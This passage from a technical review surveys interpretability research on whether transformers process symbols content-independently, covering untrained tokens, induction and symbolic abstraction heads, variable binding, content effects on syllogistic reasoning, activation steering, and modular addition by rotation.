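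They prove that a wide enough one-layer transformer, trained on enough varied examples, will answer such questions correctly. The proof assumes that only the last layer is trained and the other weights stay random. The result holds because attention can compute which positions hold the same symbol, and renaming the symbols doesn't change that. Part of the error bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, so halving that part requires quadrupling $\rho$. Here $\rho$ measures the diversity of the symbols and is the inverse of the highest probability that any one symbol appears in an example.

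Networks consisting only of MLPs provably fail the same untrained-token test, however much data they get. Li and Webb found that MLPs can also pass the reversed-role test, but every token in that test had been part of training, so the two results are compatible.

Transformers have trouble when the answer is an unseen symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that transformers with large embeddings fail even to repeat a single unseen symbol, and in their experiments larger models did worse. Copying requires a model to produce an output that was never correct in training, whereas answering "same" or "different" only requires it to compare the symbols and choose an answer it already knows.

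Their remedy adds two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, to each attention head:

$$W_K W_Q^\top \to W_K W_Q^\top + aI, \qquad W_V W_O^\top \to W_V W_O^\top + bI$$

The first change makes every vector match itself, and the second passes the attended vector through unchanged. If the model uses the same table for input and output, the copied vector points to the right token even if that token is new. Together, the changes cut the data needed for template tasks by about a factor of ten. Because they build part of a classical program's copy instruction into the architecture, they show what a transformer can do with that help rather than what ordinary training produces.

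*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that language models with a dedicated copying head repeated random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested, while ordinary models got worse as the distance grew. On sequences of 128 tokens, the models with a copying head had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Induction heads in ordinary models therefore seem to partly make up for the lack of a direct way to copy.

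### Untrained tokens that look alike

A copying route is not enough if the new symbols are indistinguishable. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found that untrained tokens end up with nearly the same vector. Training lowers the score of every token that is never the right answer, which pushes all their output vectors in much the same direction. Weight decay, a standard method that shrinks weights a little at each step, then removes the remaining differences. For plain gradient descent, they prove that each step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

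$$1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, $r$ the maximum length of the network's final vector, and $p$ the highest probability that the model gives either token. As $p$ approaches zero, the distance shrinks at every step. If $\eta\lambda$ were 0.001, less than 1 per cent of it would remain after 5,000 steps. With AdamW, the usual training method for transformers, the vectors also became much more alike, even without weight decay.

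Lazić and colleagues trained 10-layer models to write out their reasoning on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" The training data had 150 to 9,600 different symbols, and the researchers held out 100 tokens for testing. Some models had extra copying heads that add an attended token's original embedding directly to the final vector. In some, the researchers froze the embeddings or reset them to random values every 100 steps.

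| Embeddings in training | Standard model | With copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails with even one new symbol | Handles one new symbol if training was varied enough; fails when all are new |
| Frozen at random values | Handles new symbols | Handles them more accurately, or with less varied training |
| Reset throughout training | Handles new symbols if training was varied enough | Handles new symbols |
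| Reset for the first 10,000 steps only | Fails once the resets stop | Handles new symbols, except after the least varied training |

When the standard model went wrong, its written reasoning either left out the new symbol or replaced it with a familiar one.

Larger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Google deliberately left 99 tokens unused when training its Gemma 3 models. The embeddings of these tokens had an average similarity of 0.78 in the smallest model and 0.24 in the largest, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Ordinary tokens averaged 0.09 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it reached about 90 per cent accuracy within 500 steps if the symbols were adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens.

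In the five-token example of an induction head, similarity between tokens makes matching less reliable. With distinct tokens, the head put 0.97 of its attention on the right position. If A, B, C and D are all unused tokens with a similarity of 0.78 to one another, the correct record still scores 5, but the three wrong ones score 3.9 each, and attention to the right position falls to about 0.50. With a similarity of 0.24, it would be 0.93. The head follows the same procedure in each case, but on different vectors.

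### What failure and success imply

Failure with new symbols could mean that the procedure always depended on the symbols used in training, since a rule for any A and B, like one in a classical program, should work for new symbols too. It could also mean that the network has the general rule but doesn't reliably identify the new symbols. Similarly, someone who can't tell two unfamiliar letters apart will make mistakes in copying them, but may still understand what copying is.

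The logic experiments support the second reading for one kind of failure. With copying heads and enough variety, the same trained model handled one new symbol but failed when all the symbols were new. A single new symbol is easy to tell from the familiar ones, but several new symbols are hard to tell from each other. Models succeeded with frozen embeddings, which keep all the symbols distinct. This comparison is less direct, because freezing the embeddings also changes what the rest of the network learns.

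Similar vectors can't explain every failure. The standard model failed even with a single new symbol, when there was no other new symbol to confuse it with. It had apparently learned never to output tokens that hadn't been answers in training. Even models with copying heads, when trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols, lost their early ability to handle a single new symbol. These models came to depend in some way on which tokens had been correct before, which fits the first reading better.

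A network's failure to distinguish untrained tokens matters little under Shea's definition, which concerns contents that a system can represent. A vector shared by 99 tokens doesn't represent any one of them. The failure does weaken the comparison with classical variables, because a program's variable can hold a new symbol without preparation. Failure to copy a token in a new role is stronger evidence against content-independence if copying would have been correct there, because the network has a usable representation of the token but doesn't apply the procedure to it.

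Success with untrained tokens would show that the model does not rely on a separate stored entry for each one, though it could still perform worse on some than on others. A cleaner experiment would give the unused tokens in a normally trained model new vectors, as distinct as those of ordinary tokens, and leave all other weights unchanged. If the model uses the same embedding table for input and output, good copying of these tokens would show that the heads had learned a rule that extends beyond the trained vocabulary. If copying still failed, activation patching could show whether the model had failed to match the new token or to output it.

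## Do other circuits compute with variables and roles?

An ordinary induction head returns a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. This isn't enough to complete some simple patterns. Suppose a prompt's first line is "iac ilege iac", its second is "ptest yi ptest", and its third begins "ks ixe". Most people would continue with "ks", because each line ends with the item it began with.

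Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models problems of this kind. Each line followed the ABA or ABB pattern from the infant study, using tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and no two lines of a problem shared a token. A "^" followed each item except the last on a line. An induction head at the end of the prompt would therefore attend to the tokens after the earlier "^" marks, which in the example are "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe". The right answer, "ks", came after a line break, so plain copying would favour those five wrong tokens over it. Llama-3.1-70B still solved 95 per cent of the problems after two examples.

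### From tokens to variables and back

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves these problems in three stages. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the items on a line. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac". An induction head would copy the token it attends to, but this head copies only the token's place on the line. The third item then has a label marking it as the same as the first, which Yang and colleagues call the variable A. On an ABB line, the third item matches the second and gets the label B. The last items of the first two lines, "iac" and "ptest", are different tokens but get the same label.

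At the end of the prompt, "symbolic induction heads" in intermediate layers attend to the third item of each finished line, whose label is A both times, and predict that A comes next. "Retrieval heads" in later layers turn this prediction back into a token by attending to the item labeled A on the current line and copying it, which gives "ks".

The idea for the first stage came from the abstractor, a modified transformer whose attention heads compare tokens but copy only learned symbols unconnected to those tokens. This design guarantees that the output leaves out the tokens' identity. Yang and colleagues claim that ordinary training produces something similar, though without the guarantee.

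Their main test is a patching experiment with two prompts that have the same answer for different reasons.

| Run | Lines | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| Second prompt | ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks | ABB | ks |
| First prompt, with a head's output from the second | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe | ABB, if the head carries the variable | ixe |

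If the head carried the literal answer, patching would change nothing, because the answer is "ks" in both prompts. If it carries the variable, the patch should make the model apply ABB to the first prompt and answer "ixe", which is right for neither prompt. Each head's score is the change in the gap between the two logits:

$$s = \big(f(c^*)[y^*] - f(c^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c)[y^*] - f(c)[y]\big)$$

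Here $f(c)[y]$ is the logit of answer $y$ on prompt $c$. The asterisk on $c$ marks the patched run, $y$ is "ks" and $y^*$ is "ixe". If the patch lowered the logit of "ks" from 12 to 10 and raised the logit of "ixe" from 9 to 11, the score would be $1 - (-3) = 4$.

In Llama-3.1-70B, the patches worked at the third item of each finished line in early layers and at the end of the prompt in intermediate layers. A second pair of prompts kept the rule but swapped the last two tokens, so that the patch would change the token but not the variable. Those patches worked at the end of the prompt in later layers, as the account of retrieval heads predicts. Only a small fraction of the model's 5,120 heads had significant effects, and those heads attended to the predicted items.

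When the researchers ablated the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Ablating the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost none of the model's heads were left.

Both prompts in the main test contain the same tokens, so the patch can't show that a label produced by one set of tokens would work with another. Yang and colleagues also trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs for some tokens, and it was over 98 per cent accurate on outputs for completely different tokens. But a decoder shows only that the outputs contain the information, and this one had just two rules to choose from.

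Better evidence comes from a comparison with function-vector heads. The test for those heads patches in a head's average output over many prompts, here with different tokens. That average can't carry the identity of one prompt's tokens, yet the heads that scored highest were largely the symbolic induction heads, with a correlation of 0.86. This suggests that the label is the same for different tokens. It also seems to be spread over many heads, since each head alone restored less than about one percentage point of probability.

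### Different heads for different jobs

Symbolic induction heads are distinct from ordinary induction heads. Across all the heads in Llama-3.1-70B, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.11 with prefix matching, the standard measure of ordinary induction on repeated random tokens. Symbolic induction heads also differ from the concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found, which copy the meaning of a particular word. Symbolic and ordinary induction heads may still share an origin in training, since Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads begin as induction heads.

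The 13 models came from four families. With ten examples, all the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were almost perfect, and all had heads of the three kinds in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads, and none for the ABB rule. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may appear only with enough parameters or training data.

Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, because *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn abstract templates if it is trained on them exclusively. The GPT-2 models also had heads that passed the patching tests for the second and third stages. So a head can pass the test for symbolic induction in a model with little sign of the first stage, which is supposed to supply its variables. The later tests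 are therefore weaker evidence for the full three-stage account than they would seem if considered alone.

Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in two harder tasks. One used letter strings, where "i j k" becomes "i j l" and the model has to change "w x y" in the same way. The other used pairs of synonyms or antonyms, such as "rich : poor". The heads for letter strings overlapped moderately or strongly with those for ABA and ABB. For word pairs, the correlations were lower and sometimes negative. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that different tasks may use different heads. The model apparently has several mechanisms with a similar layout, rather than one that handles every kind of variable. The word-pair task also includes a step that can't be content-independent, since "poor" is the opposite of "rich" only because of what the words mean.

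### Are the variables only positions?

Yang and colleagues call the labels abstract variables because each label is the same whatever token it applies to and refers, like a pointer, to a token stored elsewhere in the text. A label meaning "first item on the line" would also have both properties. The researchers themselves say that the abstraction heads copy the matching item's relative position. In three-item lines, A is always the first item and B the second, so "predict A" and "copy the first item" are the same instruction.

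The researchers used the four-item patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC to test which description fits the symbolic induction heads. An ordinary induction head finds its target by checking which token came before it, so a symbolic version would check which variable came before. Or it might find its target by its place on the line, for example by matching the fourth place with earlier fourth places. The researchers measured how similar the heads' queries and keys were across problems and compared the results with what each hypothesis predicts.

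| | Correlation with preceding variable | Correlation with place on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Keys | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The "symbolic induction" heads seem to look up what stood in the same place on the line last time, rather than what followed A, so their name is slightly misleading. Only what they copy from that place resembles a variable.

This doesn't count against content-independence, because an item's position on a line doesn't depend on which token it is. The third item's label is also the position of its match rather than its own, and the model can find that match only by comparing tokens. That comparison may work better for some tokens than for others, as it may in an ordinary induction head.

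The result weakens the comparison with a program, where a variable called $x$ is still $x$ wherever it appears. If the labels are positions, an extra word at the start of one line would change that line's labels and could disrupt the pattern, although a person would still notice which item repeats. Testing such lines would distinguish variables from positions better than testing more problems with a fixed layout.

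The labels aren't perfectly abstract either. The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads mostly grouped by variable, but they also kept some information about the particular tokens. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model more likely implements an approximate version of the three stages. In the later version, they leave open whether the model carries out symbolic processes exactly or only approximately.

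The researchers also conclude more broadly that neural networks don't need built-in symbolic machinery, but can acquire abstract reasoning only by developing their own. The experiments support the claim that the machinery doesn't have to be built in, at least for simple patterns. Showing that networks must develop it would require ruling out every other kind of mechanism, and the researchers looked for one particular architecture in models that already did the task well.

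### Functions that rearrange positions

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced a circuit in which positions clearly serve as variables. They trained a small transformer with a two-layer encoder, which reads the problem, and a two-layer decoder, which writes the answer. Each problem defines some symbols as colours and others as functions that rearrange colours. For example, a problem might state that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". S therefore outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so "A S B" should give "blue red blue".

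After training on 10,000 problems, the model got 94 per cent of 2,000 new ones right. The definitions changed from problem to problem, so the weights could not store a fixed meaning for S. The circuit works in three steps:

1. *Unbind.* In the definition of S, each colour in the output attends to its symbol and picks up that symbol's position. D is third in "B S D" and B is first, so "pink blue pink" becomes "third, first, third".
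2. *Rebind.* In the question "A S B", A is first and B is third. Red therefore gets the position "first" and blue gets "third".
3. *Produce.* The decoder goes through "third, first, third" and each time attends to the colour with that position. The output is "blue red blue".

Tang and colleagues tested this by swapping the positions of A and B in the part of the circuit that handles the question, but not in the part that handles the definition. The main output head then attended to blue where it had attended to red, as predicted. Randomly shuffling the positions caused no systematic shift. The model's answers changed less than the head's attention did, because other heads do some of the same work. Accuracy fell from 94 to 76 per cent.

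The researchers also looked for a function vector, which here would represent what S does. Linear probes at every position identified the function no better than chance. As far as these probes can detect, the model represents the function only through the positions it attaches to the colours in the definition. Tang and colleagues contrast this with operations such as addition, where the answer isn't in the prompt and models typically rely on fixed transformations stored in their MLPs.

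The circuit treats the colours alike, but it depends heavily on the layout. In training, the function symbol always came second. When the researchers moved it to the front, writing "S A B" instead of "A S B", performance fell to chance. The apparent role of "first argument" is therefore closer to "whatever comes just before the second token". This shows that a model can apply a procedure to any of its symbols without having a general idea of an argument. It doesn't show that the circuit depends on content, because a classical program written for a fixed format could fail in the same way. The task also used just six colours, so it is weak evidence about a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A second model, which had an extra layer in each half and handled functions with up to five arguments, reached 96 per cent and developed a similar circuit.

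### Symbol processing by construction

The transformer architecture also allows less rigid circuits. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues design a language for writing programs as if-then rules over symbols, and compilers that turn those programs into transformers. They show that the language can express any computation. The resulting network's algorithm is already known from the program, so patching experiments aren't needed to find it.

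This is strong evidence that transformers can process symbols in principle. Like the existence proofs for induction heads, it doesn't show that trained models do so. Training can also produce shortcuts that a designer would have no reason to include.

### Learning to follow variables in a program

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, observed a transformer learn such shortcuts and then a general method. Their model reads 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines assigns a variable either a digit or another variable, and the last line names the variable whose value the model must give. If a program contains $k=2$, $j=k$ and $w=j$ and the last line names $w$, the model has to follow the chain back through $j$ and $k$ to answer 2. The chains have one to four steps. Other assignments are distractors, and some of them branch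 off the chain the model has to follow.

The variables are the 26 lower-case letters, and the line a variable appears on differs from one program to the next, so a fixed position is not enough to find the answer. The model has 12 layers with eight heads each, and it trained on 450,000 programs. It learned in three phases.

| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
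| 1 | 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, more or less at random |
| 2 | 1,200 to 14,000 | Rises to 56% | Favours the digit on line 1, or sometimes line 2 |
| 3 | 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises to over 99.9% | Follows chains of assignments |

The shortcut in the second phase worked so well because the researchers favoured long chains when they generated the programs, and the digit at the root of a long chain tends to be near the top of the program. In this phase the model was right over 90 per cent of the time when the answer was on line 1.

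To find the mechanism in the fully trained model, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the root of a chain and patched activations from the changed program into the original. When the program is $b=8$, $q=b$, $z=q$ and the question is the value of $z$, the digit's influence first appears at the 8. It then moves to the $b$ on the right of the second assignment, the $q$ on the right of the third, and finally the question. Heads in layers 6 and 7 handle the first step, heads in layers 7 to 9 handle the next two, and three heads in layer 11 carry the result to the output.

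One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and the third step. This is evidence that the network reuses a procedure, since the same weights do the same job at different points in a chain. The reuse is limited because each step takes up further layers, and the model has only 12, whereas a classical program could run one instruction in a loop for as long as necessary. The researchers could also trace the digit only partway along the four-step chains. The model answers those programs correctly, so the account of how it does so is incomplete.

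### The shortcut that stayed

The general mechanism replaced the shortcut for line 2 but not the one for line 1. Long after the model could follow chains, patching showed that a digit on line 1 still went straight to the end of the program by the second layer. When the answer was on line 1, changing the activation there changed the model's answer over 80 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism developed on top of the early one and overrides it when the two disagree.

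The model therefore reaches 99.9 per cent accuracy using two methods, and the program's layout determines which one produces an answer. The surviving shortcut also treats all digits alike, since it copies whatever digit is on line 1. But it is right only because the researchers' procedure tended to put the answer there. A step can thus treat all its contents alike and still be the wrong step for the task, which is why Shea's definition covers why a step is right as well as what it applies to.

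Wu and colleagues also asked whether the model stores names and values separately. They reduced the residual stream to 256 components, then used classifiers to pick out the 10 that best predicted the digit and the 26 that best predicted the variable's name. Swapping only the digit components between two programs changed the answer as predicted 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name components did so 87 per cent of the time. A later step can therefore use the value without receiving the name, which makes this separate storage much closer to a classical variable than a single code for "$b$ is 8" would be.

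The size of these subspaces limits how far the result extends. With 26 components for 26 letters, the model can give every name its own direction, so it could have learned each name separately. A head in a language model has too few dimensions to do this for its whole vocabulary. The test programs were new but used letters and digits the model had seen in training, so this is the easiest of the three kinds of test for unfamiliar symbols.

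### How language models keep track of who has what

Pretrained language models face a similar task whenever a text describes several people or things. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to connect Ann with pie and not with jam. In work from 2023, Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models do this with binding IDs, which are vectors that work like matching tags. In simplified form, the activations for the second pair are

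$$x_{\text{Ann}} = e_{\text{Ann}} + b_2, \qquad x_{\text{pie}} = e_{\text{pie}} + b'_2$$

where $e$ stands for the word and $b_2$ and $b'_2$ are the tags for the second pair. As Wu and colleagues summarise the findings, every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and Llama families used such tags, and tags from one task still worked when the experimenters transplanted them into another. This is good evidence for content-independence, since a tag that connected only people with foods would not transfer.

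Later studies concluded that models retrieve the answer by position. If a text pairs people with the foods they love, a model asked who loves pie would locate pie in, say, the second pair and then retrieve the person from that pair. But the clearest evidence came from texts with only two or three pairs, and the account predicted the models' behaviour less well in studies with seven pairs.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) extended the lists to 20 pairs or triples and tested two mechanisms besides the positional one. The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question to find the pair that contains it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer directly to the answer's place in the text.

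The experimenters designed pairs of texts for which each mechanism would produce a different answer. In a version with four names, the original text matches Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The second text matches Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They patched the vector at the last token of the second text into the original, just before the model retrieves the answer.

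| What the patched vector carries | Answer from the original text |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair in question, which is second | jam |
| The name in the question, which is Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer, which is pie | pie |
| Nothing that matters for retrieval | tea |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism because of word order. In "Tim loves tea", it can store information about Tim at the position of "tea", but it can't store information about tea at the position of "Tim", because a model of this kind never passes information backwards. So when asked who loves tea, the model can't use "tea" to find "Tim" directly. An earlier step has to find a pointer to "Tim" first. This is an example of a model working around the restriction behind Klein's argument about word order, though a pointer to one word is much simpler than a syntactic tree.

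A pointer to "pie" is also hard to distinguish from the answer "pie", which the model might already have worked out. If "pie" doesn't occur in the original text, the pointer should have nothing to refer to after the patch, while a finished answer should survive it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate test to distinguish the two and report that it confirmed the pointer.

In Gemma-2-2b, position determined the answer almost by itself when the patch pointed to the beginning or end of a 20-item list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. Many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted exactly were near the place the positional signal indicated. So the positional signal seems to be spread over several neighbouring places, while the other two each sharply favour a single place.

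The researchers found this mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, testing most of the models on two tasks and two of them on all ten. A causal model that combined the three mechanisms predicted the next-token distribution with 95 per cent agreement. Leaving out any of the three made the predictions worse. The combined model also worked on much longer texts with other material between the pairs.

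These experiments deliberately make the three mechanisms disagree. In ordinary text, all three lead to the same answer, so imprecise position information in the middle of a list does less harm than the patching results might suggest. Still, the mixture differs from a program's memory, where one exact address is enough and the fiftieth entry is as easy to fetch as the first.

Binding in these models is therefore fuzzy, but the fuzziness Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured is mainly between neighbouring places in a list, not between words with similar meanings. This is easier to reconcile with content-independence than an induction head that matches "dog" with "cat". A list containing near-synonyms, such as "sofa" and "couch", would be a harder test, because a lexical signal that relied on meaning might select the wrong entry even at the start of the list, where position is the most reliable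 guide.

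## When does content interfere with reasoning and arithmetic?

A classical program that checks arguments gives the same verdict whether an argument is about dogs or cats. People are less consistent. Compare two arguments from Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi's *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025):

- All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are canines.
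- All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats.

The two arguments have the same form, and both are valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are (and if labradors and canines exist). Yet people accept arguments like the first more readily, because they know that the second conclusion is false. They also tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as "No dogs are cats, no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines". Psychologists call this a content effect, where "content" means what the words are about rather than which tokens they are.

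Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found the same pattern in language models. Content made little difference to simple inferences, which people and models both did well. Both were less accurate on syllogisms (arguments with two premises and three terms, like the two above), and did significantly better when the content supported the logic. The effect was also large on the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Models were generally more accurate than people on that task, but content influenced them more.

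Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the effect in ten newer models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 combinations of premises. Qwen2.5-32B had the following accuracy when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The content effect is the average advantage when belief and logic agree. The advantage here is 39.1 points for valid arguments and 30.5 for invalid ones, which average to 34.8, or 0.348 on a scale where 1 means that plausibility decides every answer. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the effect fell to 0.096. In Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014. Content effects are therefore largest when models answer without writing out their reasoning, and step-by-step reasoning can almost eliminate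 them.

### A circuit for one syllogism

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They compared the logit of C, the answer they wanted, with that of B. Plain induction favours B, because "A are" has occurred once before and B came next. Kim and colleagues found heads that make exactly this mistake, and others that correct it:

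1. *Long induction.* Some heads match "A are" with the earlier "A are" and raise B's logit.
2. *Duplication.* At the second B, induction heads in layers 5 to 7 attend to the token after the first B. This seems to record that B has occurred twice.
3. *Suppression.* At C's position, a head in layer 11 reads this information and writes a vector that lowers B's logit.
4. *Moving.* Later heads carry information from C's position to the end of the text, where C overtakes B.

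The suppression head does roughly the reverse of an induction head's copying step. When it attends to one of the 26 capital letters, it strongly lowers that letter's logit. Kim and colleagues found the circuit using randomly chosen letters, and it was still necessary and sufficient when they replaced the letters with numbers or changed "All ... are" to "Each ... is". This is good evidence that the same steps work for many terms, although the tests covered only a few dozen short symbols, a small part of the vocabulary.

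The mechanism is weaker evidence of logic. "All A are B" also follows from the premises, since it is the first of them, so choosing C avoids a pointless repetition rather than an invalid conclusion. None of the four steps checks the words "all" and "some". In "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are", the repeated term is still B, and the same steps would favour C, even though "all A are C" doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues similarly conclude that the mechanism is transferable and content-independent, but that it corrects an error instead of applying abstract rules of inference.

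GPT-2 Medium scored above 60 per cent on four of the 15 syllogistic forms that are valid without further assumptions, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. It scored 24 per cent or less on seven forms, all of which have a premise with "no" or "not".

### How belief gets in

Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words, which made some premises true ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") and others false ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). Removing the circuit hurt performance on both kinds, so the model was still using it. When every other head was ablated instead, the model kept much of its performance on true premises, but not on false ones. Heads outside the circuit must therefore contribute when the premises are false, and Kim and colleagues suggest that these heads carry knowledge about the world. The evidence for this is indirect,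 because it comes from what the circuit cannot do without those heads.

Another of their tests changed only the subject, for example by replacing "men". The subject shouldn't affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans". With words, changing it reduced the right answer's lead by an average of 0.66 logits, about three times the original lead. With letters, the average change was 0.00. The spread around these averages was wide, at 1.27 for words and 0.64 for letters, so changing a letter still affected many individual prompts, but in opposite directions. Even the letter version of the task therefore depends somewhat on its terms, and belief adds a large bias on top of this.

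The effect of belief varies across other models. Llama-3.2-1B solved all of the letter problems, 81 per cent of the problems with true premises and 70 per cent of the problems with false premises. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 100, 99 and 90 per cent on the same three types. Pythia-1B did poorly on all three, and did better with false premises (43 per cent) than with true ones (31 per cent).

### Validity and plausibility in the same direction

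Bertolazzi and colleagues searched the residual stream of larger models for the source of the bias. They computed a "validity" vector by averaging the activations at the last token before the answer for arguments the model labeled valid, then subtracting the average for those it labeled invalid. They computed a "plausibility" vector in the same way from a task in which the model labeled single statements true or false. In late layers, adding or subtracting either vector reversed nearly all the model's answers on the matching task.

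In the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues examined most closely, the validity and plausibility vectors had an average cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64, out of a possible 1. The validity vector's similarity to vectors from two control tasks, one about harmful requests and one about whether one category includes another, was at most 0.17 in absolute value. Plausibility vectors could reverse judgements of validity, and validity vectors could reverse judgements of truth. Across models and prompts, content effects tended to be larger where the validity and plausibility vectors were more similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the training data are responsible, because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so the data contain few examples that separate validity from plausibility.

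Part of this may arise because "valid" and "true" both express approval. The vectors come from the position where the model is about to answer, and they have almost no effect in early layers. By the later layers, the model may largely be preparing to output one of these words. The control tasks reduce this worry but do not remove it, because their answers are less closely related to "valid" than "true" is. A shared direction for approval would explain why each vector can change the other task's answers, but not why belief affects some arguments more than others.

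The similarity also can't explain why the content effect was much smaller when the models wrote out their reasoning, because the similarity was about the same whether or not they did. The difference may lie in the intermediate steps, but the similarity was measured only at the final token.

### Reducing the effect by changing activations

If a model computes whether an argument is valid and belief then distorts its answer, changing the activations might remove the distortion. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations on the validity task, subtracted the average on the plausibility task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations for every argument. In Qwen2.5-32B the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The errors depended less on belief but were almost as common. The added vector was the same for every argument, so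 it could not supply information about any one of them. If belief had been distorting the output of a flawless logical procedure, accuracy should have risen much more.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) built their steering vector from the difference between activations that led to correct answers and those that led to wrong ones. In the smallest Llama model, which has one billion parameters, the vector raised accuracy from 58.2 to 73.6 per cent and cut the content effect from 44.0 to 6.4 points. In Gemma-2-9B, it cut the effect from 8.5 to 1.9 points but slightly lowered accuracy. It did not help two models with three billion parameters.

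These content effects are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Valentino and colleagues' measure also counts differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. A model that always answered "invalid" would have a content effect of zero on Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure and 50 points on this one, even though content had no influence on its answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a general preference for one answer. This seems likely, because adding the vector generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments and subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones.

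For the two models that hadn't responded, Valentino and colleagues chose the steering direction separately for each argument. They stored activations from training arguments labelled valid or invalid, found those most similar to the new argument's activations, and steered towards the majority label. Accuracy in the three-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent. But the majority vote is a separate classifier, and the steering makes the model output the classifier's answer. The experiment shows that the activations contain more information about validity than the model's own answers reflect. As with any probe, it doesn't show that the model has a general procedure for using that information.

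The vectors also transferred unevenly to other reasoning tasks. On a test of deduction from several premises, they raised the small Llama model's accuracy from 49.6 to 53.6 per cent and lowered Gemma's from 62.2 to 52.2. If the vectors removed the influence of content from reasoning in general, they should have helped both models.

Training can also reduce the effect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced real things. The model reached 96.3 per cent accuracy with a content effect of 2.2 points. This fits the experiments on induction heads, where training on varied symbols favoured a procedure that did not depend on particular symbols.

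### Adding by rotation

Arithmetic raises a different problem, because the right answer depends on which numbers are in the question. In modular addition, sums start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Small networks that learn modular addition use a method that people can write down.

The network treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Turning through both angles gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. A network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and can combine two angles with the standard identities:

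$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

For 270° the cosine and sine are 0 and −1, and for 150° they are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by how close its angle is to the result:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(60^\circ - 30^\circ c)$$

The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. The margin over the neighbours is small, so networks use several circles with different step sizes. Adding a second circle with steps of 150° gives the right answer a total of 2, while the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1.

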